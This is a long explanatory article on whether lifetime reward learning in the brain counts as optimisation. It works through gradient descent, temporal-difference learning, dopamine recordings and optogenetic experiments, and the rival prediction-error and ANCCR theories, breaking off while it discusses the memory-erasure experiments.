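# Reward learning in the human brain as an optimisation process

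## What does it mean to call a lifetime of learning optimisation?

Reward learning is the process by which an animal or a person comes to act differently because earlier actions turned out well or badly. A rat that finds water behind one door and nothing behind another soon heads for the first door. This requires a lasting change in the rat's brain, which most neuroscientists think lies chiefly in the strengths of the connections between nerve cells. Many of them describe how these changes build up over a lifetime as optimisation, the same sort of process engineers use to train artificial neural networks. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how artificial systems come to have their goals, are also interested in the comparison because it bears on where human motives come from. But "optimisation" has several meanings, and the claim that lifetime learning is optimisation is nearly impossible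 to deny in some senses and quite doubtful in others.

### The brain, briefly

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends short electrical pulses along a fibre to other neurons. It meets each of them at a synapse, where a pulse typically releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to send pulses. The strength of the synapse is the size of this effect. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) estimates that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons with more than a thousand synapses each, which makes at least 100 trillion strengths.

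Synaptic plasticity is change in the strength of synapses. The canonical examples, according to *Neural plasticity and learning* (2026), are long-term potentiation (a lasting increase) and long-term depression (a lasting decrease). Many other features of the brain also change over time, including the electrical properties of single neurons and the number of synapses. In *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, Bredenberg and Savin (2023) explain that synaptic strength is a leading candidate for what learning changes because many synapses change easily, the changes can persist, and experimenters have associated them with memory, sensory development, learning from reward and recovery from stroke. But a precise link between plasticity and the behaviour it is supposed to improve is still missing.

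Research on reward often involves the cortex, the striatum and the midbrain dopamine neurons. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and much of perception, planning and the control of movement depends on it. The striatum lies below it, deep in the forebrain, where it receives input from most of the cortex and helps to select actions. It is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) lists among the brain's specialised systems for learning from reward. The striatum also receives a dense supply of fibres from the midbrain dopamine neurons. These cells are few, but their fibres branch to release the chemical dopamine across wide areas, and their firing may signal how far an outcome exceeded expectations.

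Two older regions connect all this to the body. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors and regulates things like water balance, temperature and energy stores. The brainstem, whose top end is the midbrain, joins the brain to the spinal cord. It relays taste and pain signals and runs reflexes such as swallowing. When a thirsty rat drinks, these regions are among the first to detect the reward.

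### Parameters, objectives and gradients

In mathematics, to optimise is to adjust some quantities so as to make another quantity as large or as small as possible. The adjustable quantities are the parameters. The quantity they affect is the objective, or, when the aim is to make it small, the loss. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, write the usual procedure as a repeated update,

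θ ← θ − η d

where θ is the list of parameters, d is a direction of change and η is the step size. Everything hangs on how one picks d.

Suppose that a rat gets water by pressing a bar, and that two synapses drive the muscle. The neuron behind one of them fires at a rate of 1, the neuron behind the other at a rate of 2. If the strengths are w₁ and w₂, the force on the bar is w₁ + 2w₂. Suppose also that the bar works best at a force of 4, and take as the loss the square of the miss:

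L = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 4)²

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the force is 2, the miss is 2 and the loss is 4. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. Here it is (−4, −8), so raising w₁ by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.04, and raising w₂ by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.08. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the step size and subtracts the result from the parameters. With a step size of 0.05, w₁ becomes 1.2 and w₂ becomes 0.9, which makes the force 3 and the loss 1. One more step gives w₁ = 1.3 and w₂ = 1.1, with a force of 3.5 and a loss of 0.25.

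The second synapse changed twice as much as the first because its neuron was twice as active, and so had twice the influence on the force. Dividing up the changes according to influence is easy with two synapses, but with 100 trillion arranged in long chains, it is the hardest part of the subject.

Learning can also work without following the gradient exactly. According to Bredenberg and Savin's review, small changes lower the loss if multiplying each parameter's change by its entry in the gradient and adding up the products gives a negative number. For example, raising w₁ by 0.3 and lowering w₂ by 0.1 from their starting strengths gives −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 3.61, even though w₂ moved in the wrong direction. Engineers mostly train artificial networks with stochastic gradient descent, which, as García Fernández and colleagues explain, replaces the true gradient with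 an estimate from a small random batch of examples. These networks follow the gradient only on average, so it would be odd to require the brain to follow its own more closely.

### Reward, value and policy

The bar-pressing example is unrealistic because its loss contains the correct force, 4, which a rat is never told. The rat finds out only whether a press brings water. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this situation, in which the learner is told how well it did but not what it should have done. In *Frozen algorithms*, Raman and O'Leary (2021) compare it to practising a tennis serve with a coach who marks each serve out of ten without comment.

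Reward is the immediate signal of how good or bad an outcome is for the learner. Value is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come from a situation or an action. If a dry corridor leads to a full water bottle, a thirsty rat that has been there before gets zero reward in the corridor but gives it a high value. This estimate can be wrong. If an experimenter takes the bottle away, the corridor keeps its high value until experience corrects it. The policy is the rule, stored in the parameters, that turns situations into actions, such as "at this junction, go right four times out of five".

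For such a learner, the objective is usually the total reward it can expect over time if it follows its current policy, often with distant rewards counting for less. The objective is therefore different from a reward, which arrives at a particular moment, because it is an expectation over many possible futures.

### The comparison, and why neuroscientists took it up

Laid side by side, the two kinds of learning match up like this.

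| Training an artificial network | Proposed counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|
| Parameters: the weights of the connections | The strengths of synapses |
| Update rule: usually a form of gradient descent | Synaptic plasticity |
| Training data: examples or simulated situations | Experience |
| Training signal: a loss or reward that a program computes | Reward, from outcomes such as water, food or pain |
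| Architecture: a layout that the engineer picks | Wiring that genes and development lay down |
| Objective: a formula that the engineer writes | In dispute |

In *How learning unfolds in the brain*, Hennig, Oby and colleagues (2021) call this the "optimization framework" and define learning as the outcome of optimising an objective with a learning rule, subject to constraints. The framework appealed to researchers mainly because of empirical evidence. When they trained an artificial network on a task and compared it with recordings from animals doing the same task, the activity of the artificial units often closely resembled that of the neurons, even in its odd features. Training had produced these features without anyone designing them, which suggested that a similar process might have produced them in the animals.

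I would not rely too heavily on that argument, and neither would most people who use it. The resemblances mostly concern networks that have finished learning, and two very different learning processes can produce the same result. The resemblances also don't single out an objective. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which models with different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well.

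Experimenters have used brain-computer interfaces to observe the route that learning takes. In the studies that Hennig and colleagues describe, a monkey steers a cursor through the activity of about 90 recorded units in its motor cortex, and the experimenter sets the formula that converts activity into cursor movement. Performance at any instant is then a known function of the neural activity, so experimenters can test whether the activity changes in a direction that improves performance. When they change the formula, the monkey has to learn to control the cursor again. Monkeys improve, but within a day they improve most on formulas that suit patterns of joint activity their neurons already produce, and new patterns take weeks of practice to appear. Large shifts in activity also follow events as irrelevant as a pause in the task, and some of these shifts make performance worse. Hennig and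 colleagues say an optimisation account must accommodate such findings, but they still call the framework a promising start.

Some rows of the table fit less well than others. Learning does not always require synaptic change, since a circuit can sometimes correct its output by altering its inputs. An infant's brain grows and prunes huge numbers of synapses, so early in life the architecture changes along with the parameters. Unlike a training set, an animal's experience depends partly on its own actions, and hardly any of it is labelled. The amount of experience differs too. Zador points out that a year has only on the order of ten million seconds for learning, so a child would have to ask a question every second to match the ten million labelled examples used to train one image-recognition system.

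The bottom row is the most troublesome. An engineer knows the objective because they chose it. A teacher who shows a child pictures of animals also has an objective, that the child should name them correctly, but a different one, such as earning the teacher's smile, may drive the changes in the child's brain.

### Evolution is a different process

Zador describes two nested processes. In the outer one, natural selection favours some genomes over others across generations, according to how many offspring their carriers leave. In the inner one, experience changes synapses within a single lifetime. Learning acts on synaptic strengths directly, whereas evolution affects them only through the genome. Even if evolution optimised the brain, the brain need not optimise the same thing evolution did.

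The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Naming one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about three billion letters and holds a gigabyte at most. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the shortfall for the cortex alone at five to six orders of magnitude. Genes must therefore specify rules for wiring the brain rather than each connection.

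Such rules can still do a lot before any learning starts. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In an artificial test of the same idea, Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a network of about 600,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits into a second network, about 300 times smaller, that generated the first one's weights. The regenerated network got 94 per cent of new digits right with no further training, against about 98 per cent for a fully trained one. Both loops in that experiment used gradient descent, so it shows that a small "genome" can carry useful abilities, but not how real evolution finds them.

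Reward learning belongs to the inner process. A rat's synapses receive signals about water, food and pain, but not about how many descendants the rat will have. Evolution did much to determine which outcomes count, but lifetime learning may improve something other than reproductive success. The rest of this account concerns what happens within one life.

### Three claims of increasing strength

In the weakest sense, reward learning is optimisation if it makes behaviour better at obtaining reward. It is hard to dispute that reward learning tends to do this, though performance often settles below the best possible level and sometimes does not improve at all. Calling it optimisation in this sense reveals very little about mechanism, because the word applies so widely. As Marblestone and colleagues remark, one can describe the laws of physics as minimising a quantity, and evolution as optimising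 fitness.

A stronger claim is that synaptic changes, on average, follow the gradient of some measure. Raman and O'Leary show that part of this claim holds for any rule that reduces a loss through small synaptic changes. Those changes must on average move against the gradient of that loss, even if nothing in the circuit computes a gradient. How closely they line up with the gradient remains open. In the bar-pressing example, the step that moved one synapse the wrong way still reduced the loss, but only by 0.39, while the gradient step reduced it by 3. A brain whose synaptic changes were mostly irrelevant to the loss, but leaned slightly in the right direction, would satisfy the claim only weakly.

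Researchers disagree about how closely learning in the brain resembles gradient descent. Marblestone and colleagues argue that the brain can efficiently approximate the gradient through many layers of neurons. García Fernández and colleagues think biological learning looks more like trial and error, with random variation followed by reinforcement of whatever worked. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) notes that several plasticity rules neuroscientists attribute to real circuits often lack any clear interpretation as gradient descent.

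Even if learning reduces some measure, it can be hard to identify which one. Bredenberg and Savin point out that infinitely many objectives can share the same minimum. For instance, squared error and absolute error both reach zero at the same synaptic strengths, so an observer who saw only where learning ended up could not tell which of them it had reduced.

The strongest claim is that the brain represents the measure explicitly, meaning that some pattern of neural activity stands for the objective and learning uses it. This does not follow from the claim about gradients. In the example, updating w₁ and w₂ requires the miss and the activity of each input neuron, but not the loss, which is the squared miss. Similarly, neurons can signal reward, or the difference between reward and expectation, without representing total expected reward.

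*Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) denies that the brain has a unified cost function (another name for a loss). Marblestone and colleagues propose that it has many cost functions, which differ between brain areas and change as a child grows. Bredenberg and Savin consider a similar possibility, in which interacting systems have goals that only partly overlap. These positions are close, because a brain with many local objectives may well have no global one. A rat could get steadily better at finding water through synaptic changes that track a gradient quite closely, without any circuit that represents how well it is doing overall.

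## How does the brain register that an outcome beat expectations?

An animal learns little from an outcome it already expected. The classic evidence is an effect called blocking, which Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace to Leon Kamin's experiments on rats. Suppose that food follows a light until a rat reliably looks for food when the light comes on. The experimenter then adds a tone, so that the light and tone together come before the same food. Although the tone now predicts food as reliably as the light does, the rat hardly responds when it later hears the tone alone. Pairing a cue with food is therefore not enough for learning. The outcome must also differ from what the animal expected, and for rewards this difference is called the reward prediction error.

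### Temporal-difference learning

The most influential early model of blocking, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, compares reward with expectation once per trial and does not represent time within the trial. An animal moving through the world can't wait until a trial ends to check its predictions, because it would have to remember which ones to correct. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method for correcting predictions without waiting for the trial to end, which they called temporal-difference learning.

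The derivation starts from the definition of value. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards that arrive at the next moment, the one after it and so on, the value of the present situation is

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E means the average over possible futures, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Every term after the first contains γ. Taking it out leaves r₂ + γr₃ + …, whose average is just the value one moment later. Calling that V′ gives

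V = E[r₁ + γV′]

True values satisfy this equation. A learner's estimates usually don't, and the mismatch is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r₁ + γV′ − V

where V and V′ now stand for the estimates. The learner then corrects its earlier estimate by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

V ← V + αδ

All the ingredients of δ are available one moment later, so nothing has to wait for the end of the trial. The method corrects one guess using another, which sounds circular, but real reward enters at each step and keeps the guesses honest. (Since V′ is itself an estimate that depends on the parameters, the update is not quite gradient descent on the squared error.)

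*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) connects this with synapses by building the value estimate V from input signals. Each input i has an activity xᵢ and a strength wᵢ, and V is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. At each moment, every strength changes by αxᵢδ, the product of a learning rate α, the input's own activity and an error δ that all the inputs share. This rule produces blocking. If the light already has a strength of 1 and the tone a strength of 0, the two together predict a reward of 1. When a reward of 1 arrives, the error is 0, so the tone's strength does not change.

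### A worked example

In a simple example, a cue is followed one moment later by a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting (γ = 1). The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the value of waiting for it can be held at 0. Each trial then has two errors. When the cue appears, the error is 0 + V(cue) − 0, or V(cue). When the reward arrives and the trial ends, the error is 1 + 0 − V(cue), or 1 − V(cue).

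| Trial | V(cue) at the start | Error at the cue | Error when reward is due | V(cue) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward omitted after many trials | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The error at the reward halves each time, while the error at the cue grows. Once the cue fully predicts the reward, only the cue's arrival is surprising. If the reward then fails to come, the error is negative and the cue loses half its value.

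The error at the cue can train the value of whatever came earlier. Suppose a light always comes one moment before the cue. On trial 2, the cue's appearance produces an error of 0.5, which raises the light's value from 0 to 0.25, although no reward has ever come directly after the light. Over many trials, value spreads back to earlier events, one step at a time.

The same error can train a policy. Schultz and colleagues imagine a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze and reaches a dead end only many steps later. If the rat has useful estimates of each position's value, the estimated value drops at the turn itself, and the resulting negative error can discourage that choice right away. The rat can then improve its behaviour by repeating actions followed by a positive error and avoiding those followed by a negative one, without remembering the whole route.

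### Recordings from monkeys

By the mid-1990s, Wolfram Schultz had spent more than a decade recording from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and it received a drop of fruit juice. The 1997 article compared these neurons' activity with the temporal-difference error, and the two match at nearly every point.

In an untrained monkey, which corresponds to trial 1, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice, which nothing had yet predicted. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on. The neurons now fired a burst at the light and did not respond to the juice, as in the row for many trials. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its background rate at the moment the juice would normally have come, which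 is the negative error in the last row. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, summarise earlier recordings that correspond to the middle rows, in which the response to reward shrank and the response to the cue grew as learning went on.

A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so Schultz and colleagues treat its output as the error added to a steady background rate. The neuron fires at the background rate when the error is zero and below it when the outcome is worse than predicted. A morsel of apple and juice produced similar bursts of firing, while puffs of air to the hand produced none. This suggests that the neurons signal how much better or worse than predicted an outcome was as a single number, without detail about the kind of reward.

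The example doesn't explain all of the findings. When the juice didn't come, the neurons' firing dipped more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time, so the monkey's brain must have tracked the delay internally. Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate input for each moment since the light came on, but admitted that virtually nothing was known about how a brain might do the same. When juice came half a second early, the neurons fired a burst at its arrival but showed no dip at the usual time. The equations reproduce this only if the early juice also cancels the prediction that juice is still on its way. The neurons also fired bursts the first few times a new object appeared, even when it predicted nothing. Each type of response appeared in only 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons.

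Other laboratories have since found error-like dopamine signals in other species, in other tasks and with other recording methods, and Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They note that it is clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area (a part of the midbrain) to the nucleus accumbens (the lower front part of the striatum). The resemblance does not show that the signal causes learning, so experimenters had to produce the signal themselves to test whether it does.

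### Putting an error where there was none

In blocking, an animal learns nothing about a new cue added to one that already fully predicts a reward, because the predicted reward produces no error. If dopamine bursts act as the error, triggering one artificially when the reward arrives should make the animal learn about the new cue.

Steinberg and colleagues ran this test with optogenetics, in which a virus makes chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein so that light from an implanted fibre can activate them. Over about two weeks of daily sessions, their rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the same sugar water followed. In one group, each delivery on those days came with one second of light pulses through the fibre, which activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area.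 A second group received the pulses between trials. A third received them with the sugar water but lacked the gene that the virus needs, so the pulses had no effect on their dopamine neurons.

A day later, the experimenters showed all the rats the flashing light alone. The rats whose dopamine neurons had fired along with the sugar water spent more time at the port than either control group, as if they had learned to expect sugar when the light flashed. The difference was clear on the first of three test trials. Averaged over all three, it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), perhaps because the rats soon noticed that no sugar was coming.

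The same team also tried to mask a negative error. They trained rats to expect sugar water, then either replaced it with plain water or gave nothing. Rats normally soon stop checking the port. Those that received dopamine stimulation when the sugar was due kept checking for longer, and among rats given nothing, the difference lasted into the next day without further stimulation. The stimulated rats still checked less than before. The artificial burst may have been too weak to cancel the natural dip in dopamine, or other circuits may have been suppressing the habit.

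Monkeys show similar results. The 2019 review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which one picture came before juice plus dopamine stimulation and another before juice alone. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the first picture, and their dopamine neurons responded to it more strongly.

### A bigger error or a better reward?

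Both rat experiments have an alternative explanation. Rats will work to have their dopamine neurons stimulated, so perhaps the stimulation made the sugar water more rewarding. A better reward than expected would cause a real prediction error somewhere in the brain, and the rats would learn about the flashing light because of that error. Dopamine would then be part of the reward, r₁, rather than the error, δ.

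Steinberg and colleagues tested this by pairing stimulation with one of two equally attractive flavours of sugar water. Afterwards the rats did not prefer the flavour paired with stimulation, which is indirect evidence against the idea.

Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, tested more directly whether stimulating dopamine neurons acts as a reward or as an error. They stimulated the neurons both during initial training with one cue and later, when a second cue was added. Say the food is worth 1 and the stimulation, if it is a reward, adds 0.5. The first cue should come to predict 1.5. When the second cue is added, the total is still 1.5, so nothing is surprising and the rats should learn nothing about that cue. If the stimulation instead acts as an error, it can't become expected, because an error is what remains after expectations are subtracted,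 so the rats should learn about the second cue.

Rats that had received stimulation with food in both phases learned about the added cue. At the test, they spent as much time at the food cup for that cue as for a control cue that nothing had blocked. Three comparison groups, which got stimulation at other times or lacked the light-sensitive protein, spent at least 10 percentage points less time there for the added cue than for the control cue. A commentary by Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discusses work that distinguishes between the two explanations and also concludes that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error, not simply by changing the reward's perceived worth.

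The argument assumes that the laser sets the error to some positive value whatever the rat expects. If the laser only added 0.5 to the error the brain normally computes, the first cue's value would rise to 1.5, at which point the brain's own error of −0.5 would cancel the added 0.5. The second cue would then stay blocked, as it would if stimulation were a reward. The result therefore rules out the simple extra-reward explanation and is consistent with the laser overriding the error signal.

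Usypchuk and colleagues regard the matter as settled, but allow that some dopamine neurons may signal reward itself and that stimulation may act as a reward when animals work for it. Others dispute what the error represents. In the rat experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), cues that preceded dopamine stimulation became linked to later events without gaining value of their own.

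### Where the subtraction happens

Dopamine neurons can signal δ only if some circuit computes γV′ − V, the change in value from one moment to the next. In 1997 Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the midbrain received this difference from elsewhere. The striatum was a natural place to look, because its neurons carry value-like signals and send output back towards the dopamine neurons. There is also evidence that dopamine creates such signals. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025), mice learned by trial and error which choice earned them dopamine stimulation and a sound, and this alone was enough to produce signals of each action's value in the striatum.

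In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, traced the loop in both directions. They first replaced natural reward with stimulation of dopamine fibres in the lateral part of the nucleus accumbens, at a strength matched to a drop of water. Mice smelled one of two odours, and stimulation usually followed one of them. Over days of training, dopamine release there developed the familiar pattern, with a rise at the predictive odour, a smaller response to stimulation that the odour had predicted, and a dip when the stimulation failed to come. The rise and the dip were small, around 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water.

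The main output neurons of the striatum come in two types, D1 and D2, named after the dopamine receptors they carry. Training strengthened the response of D1 neurons to the predictive odour and left D2 neurons unchanged. The D1 neurons did not react to the dopamine itself. Their activity resembled an estimate of value, which should reflect a coming reward but not its arrival.

The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in mice that had not been trained in the task. Dopamine neurons fired a burst that peaked within 50 to 100 milliseconds, followed by a delayed inhibition. When the D1 activity stopped, dopamine firing dipped. The burst was unexpected because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact. The most likely explanation is that D1 neurons also silence other cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons, but nobody has yet identified the exact pathway.

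Because the burst is followed by a delayed dip, the dopamine neurons in effect receive current D1 activity minus D1 activity from slightly earlier. Trial 3 of the example shows how this could work. When the cue appears, D1 activity jumps from 0 to 0.75 and dopamine rises by 0.75. A moment later the delayed negative effect arrives and cancels the rise. When the reward is due, the prediction ends and D1 activity falls back to 0, but the delayed effect of −0.75 remains. If a reward of 1 arrives by some other pathway at the same time, the sum is 0.25, which is the error in the table. If no reward arrives, dopamine dips by 0.75.

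Campbell and colleagues tested seven patterns of stimulation, including steady trains of different lengths and strengths and ramps that sped up or slowed down. D1 neurons followed each pattern closely, while dopamine followed changes in the stimulation. A mathematical model that took a single difference over time explained about 81 per cent of the variation in dopamine recordings not used to fit it. Leaving out the difference made the predictions worse, and adding further differences did not improve them.

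Dopamine also showed slight signs of discounting. If value stays constant at V, the error is γV − V, which is 0 without discounting and slightly negative with it. During long steady stimulation, dopamine settled below its background level, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. The balance between the burst and the dip gave an estimate for γ of 0.53 per second. An earlier study of mice that waited for rewards had found 0.56, though another had found about 0.9. If 0.53 were the animal's overall discount factor, a reward ten seconds away would be worth less than a five-hundredth of an immediate one, which seems far too steep a discount for an animal that forages. Campbell and colleagues suggest that neurons with different discount factors combine to produce the animal's behaviour, but this idea still needs testing.

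In another experiment, the team trained mice to expect real water after an odour, then temporarily silenced the lateral accumbens with a drug. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to predicted water grew sharply, while the response to unpredicted water stayed the same. Lowering V in the equations has the same effects. For example, if the cue's value drops from 1 to 0.4, the error at the cue also drops to 0.4 and the error at the reward rises from 0 to 0.6.

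### How far the circuit goes

The circuit works in untrained mice, which suggests that its ability to subtract forms during development and that experience only has to supply the values. Kauê Costa, who was not involved in the study, says in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) that reward learning may not need the higher brain areas that researchers had usually thought such computations involved.

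Costa was less sure how well the findings apply to mice in natural settings. The team measured facial movements after the odour training, and he would find the case stronger if they showed that the stimulation changed what mice choose. The animals were also awake, so other regions could have contributed to the response. Vijay Namboodiri pointed out that the results don't rule out his rival theory, in which dopamine signals whether one event caused another, because that theory also requires comparing the present with the recent past. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference learning, or even on dopamine.

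Nathaniel Daw, who admired the study, asked where the error signals go after they leave the dopamine neurons, how each brain area that receives them uses them, and how the brain decides what a reward is worth. These are the main questions the study leaves open. In the worked example the reward was 1 by assumption, and in the mice the experimenters set the strength of the laser. But when a thirsty animal drinks water, its own brain has to determine the water's value.

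## Does dopamine carry a prediction error or something else?

Several signals would look like a prediction error in the experiments described so far. As a monkey learns that a light comes before juice, the light becomes a predictor of juice, a likely cause of it and a prompt to reach for the lever. The dopamine response that develops to the light could be tracking any of these. Telling them apart requires situations in which each signal should change differently. Researchers have created many since 2022, and the results do not all favour the same theory.

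### Looking back from the reward

An animal can connect a tone with food by predicting how often food will follow the tone, or by waiting until food arrives and checking how often the tone came before it. Temporal-difference learning relies on prediction, but *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the brain mainly looks back from rewards to the cues that came before them. Rewards are rarer than cues, so searching memory at each reward should take less effort than making a prediction at every cue. This is the rival theory of Vijay Namboodiri, whose San Francisco laboratory ran the study.

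The two calculations can give very different answers. Suppose that in one hour a mouse hears 100 tones and gets ten drops of sugar water, each just after a tone. Sugar follows only 10 per cent of the tones, but a tone precedes 100 per cent of the drops. Bayes' rule converts one figure into the other:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

Here that is 1 × 10/100, or 0.1. An animal that stores only the backward figure can therefore still work out what to expect if it also tracks how common tones and rewards are.

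In the model, the animal keeps a fading memory of recent events. When a reward arrives, it compares how strongly it remembers the tone at that moment with how strongly it remembers the tone on average. If the memory is stronger than average, the tone precedes rewards more often than chance would produce. The animal converts this backward measure into a forward one, how well the tone predicts reward, then combines the two and subtracts whatever another event already explains. In this theory, dopamine signals the resulting quantity, called the "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). A high value marks an event whose causes are worth learning, such as sugar, which has this status from birth, or a tone that has become a cause of sugar.

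ANCCR also reproduces blocking and most of the other classic results, so the team designed eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest.

The simplest test used mice that had never taken part in an experiment. Drops of sugar water arrived at random, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine carries a prediction error, the dopamine response should start at its maximum, because nothing had predicted the first drops, and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. ANCCR predicts a response that starts low and grows, because a mouse that has had few rewards has little evidence from which to estimate a contingency. The response grew in every mouse, and a growing taste for sugar probably doesn't explain this, since the mice licked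 eagerly from the first drop.

Most of the other tests used a tone that came a few seconds before sugar. When the team permanently lengthened the delay from 3 to 9 seconds, the mice soon adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, although discounting should have reduced it. When the sugar stopped coming, the dopamine response to the tone outlasted the licking. With two cues in sequence, the responses to both grew together at first, whereas temporal-difference learning should attach value to the later cue before passing it back to the earlier one. The researchers also kept dopamine neurons suppressed from the second cue until the reward. The temporal-difference model predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but they all learned, and the first cue came to evoke a dopamine response.

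A temporal-difference error depends on how the animal divides its experience into states, the situations to which it attaches values. Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that the tests counted against only the usual assumptions about states, and that other assumptions might fit the data. Because theorists can choose the states freely, the team considered the general theory impossible to refute as it stood.

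### What mice expect between trials

One of the eleven tests added free sugar between trials. Sugar still followed the tone every time, but the dopamine response to the tone fell. A temporal-difference model that ignores the time between trials cannot explain this. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues at Uchida's Harvard laboratory ran a similar experiment with an extra control. They trained 30 mice to expect water after odour A. Water followed odour A 75 per cent of the time and never followed odour B. On 40 per cent of trials, the mice received neither an odour nor water.

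One group of mice then began to receive unsignalled water on three quarters of those empty trials. Another group received the same extra water, but a new odour, C, signalled it. The backward calculation gives the same value for both groups, because odour A precedes half of the water deliveries in each. The standard forward measure of contingency, which subtracts the chance of water without odour A from the chance with it, is also the same for both (0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25).

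The mice that received unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. Those that received announced water kept licking as before, and their dopamine response fell much less.

Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference if waiting has a value. In the earlier worked example, waiting for the cue had a value of 0, so a fully learned cue produced an error of 1. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the same cue produces an error of 0.6, even though it predicts water just as reliably. Announced water raises the value of waiting less because it is always at least one odour and one delay away, whereas unannounced water may come at the next moment.

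How well this works depends on the states. Qian and colleagues compared several versions:

| What the model assumes about the time between trials | Predicted dopamine response to odour A |
|---|---|
| No states at all | No change in either group |
| Perfect timing throughout | Similar falls in both groups |
| One unchanging "context" | The right pattern, but only with implausibly steep discounting |
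| A growing belief that the next trial is about to start | The right pattern with realistic discounting |

In the last version, the mouse can't tell whether it is in an early waiting period or close to the next trial, so it weights the value of each state by how likely it thinks that state is. This version also fits how the mice licked. After odour B, which meant no water for at least ten seconds, mice that had been getting unannounced water stopped licking and then gradually started again.

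A critic could object that the researchers chose these states to fit the data, so the team also trained small artificial networks on the sequence of odours and water alone, using temporal-difference errors. The networks reproduced the main results and developed internal states much like the hand-built ones. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their training method is not biologically realistic. ANCCR did worse, as none of the roughly 21,000 parameter combinations the team tried produced the observed difference between the groups.

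### Rewards that erase a memory

Namboodiri's group replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) that an animal may start to treat two odours as the same kind of thing when both lead to water. Every drop of announced water then still follows "one of those odours", which preserves what the mouse has learned about odour A. Unannounced water follows neither odour, so it does not preserve that learning. The Harvard mice had learned about odour C unusually fast, which suggests that they did generalise in this way. ANCCR fits the results with this addition, but it was made after the fact, much like the belief states added to the prediction-error account.

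The same group also ran a new experiment that better separates the theories. In ANCCR, the stored association is the share of rewards that a cue preceded, and it can change only when a reward arrives. Playing a tone without sugar should therefore stop the licking but leave the memory intact, while giving sugar without the tone should erase it. In a plain temporal-difference learner, the tone without sugar should erase the memory, but sugar without the tone cannot change it, because the learner changes only the synapses of active inputs.

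The mice learned that tones A and B each led to sugar half the time. For some of them, the experimenters then played only tone A, without sugar, until the mice stopped responding to it. Others heard unrewarded tone A mixed with trials in which tone B still led to sugar. The experimenters then left both tones unrewarded for a while before restoring the original arrangement. Mice that had heard tone A on its own went back to licking for it within a few trials. Those that had heard it mixed with rewarded tone B trials took as long to relearn the response as they had to learn it the first time, and 40 per cent of them never recovered it.

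Prediction-error theorists explain quick relearning by proposing that animals store separate memories for separate inferred contexts, such as a period when tones are rewarded and a period when they aren't. One such model could account for both groups. To test it, the experimenters gave other mice five days of unrewarded tone A alone, then sugar with tone B on later days. By then the memory of tone A should have been protected from change. The sugar still slowed relearning for tone A, although it came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to that tone.

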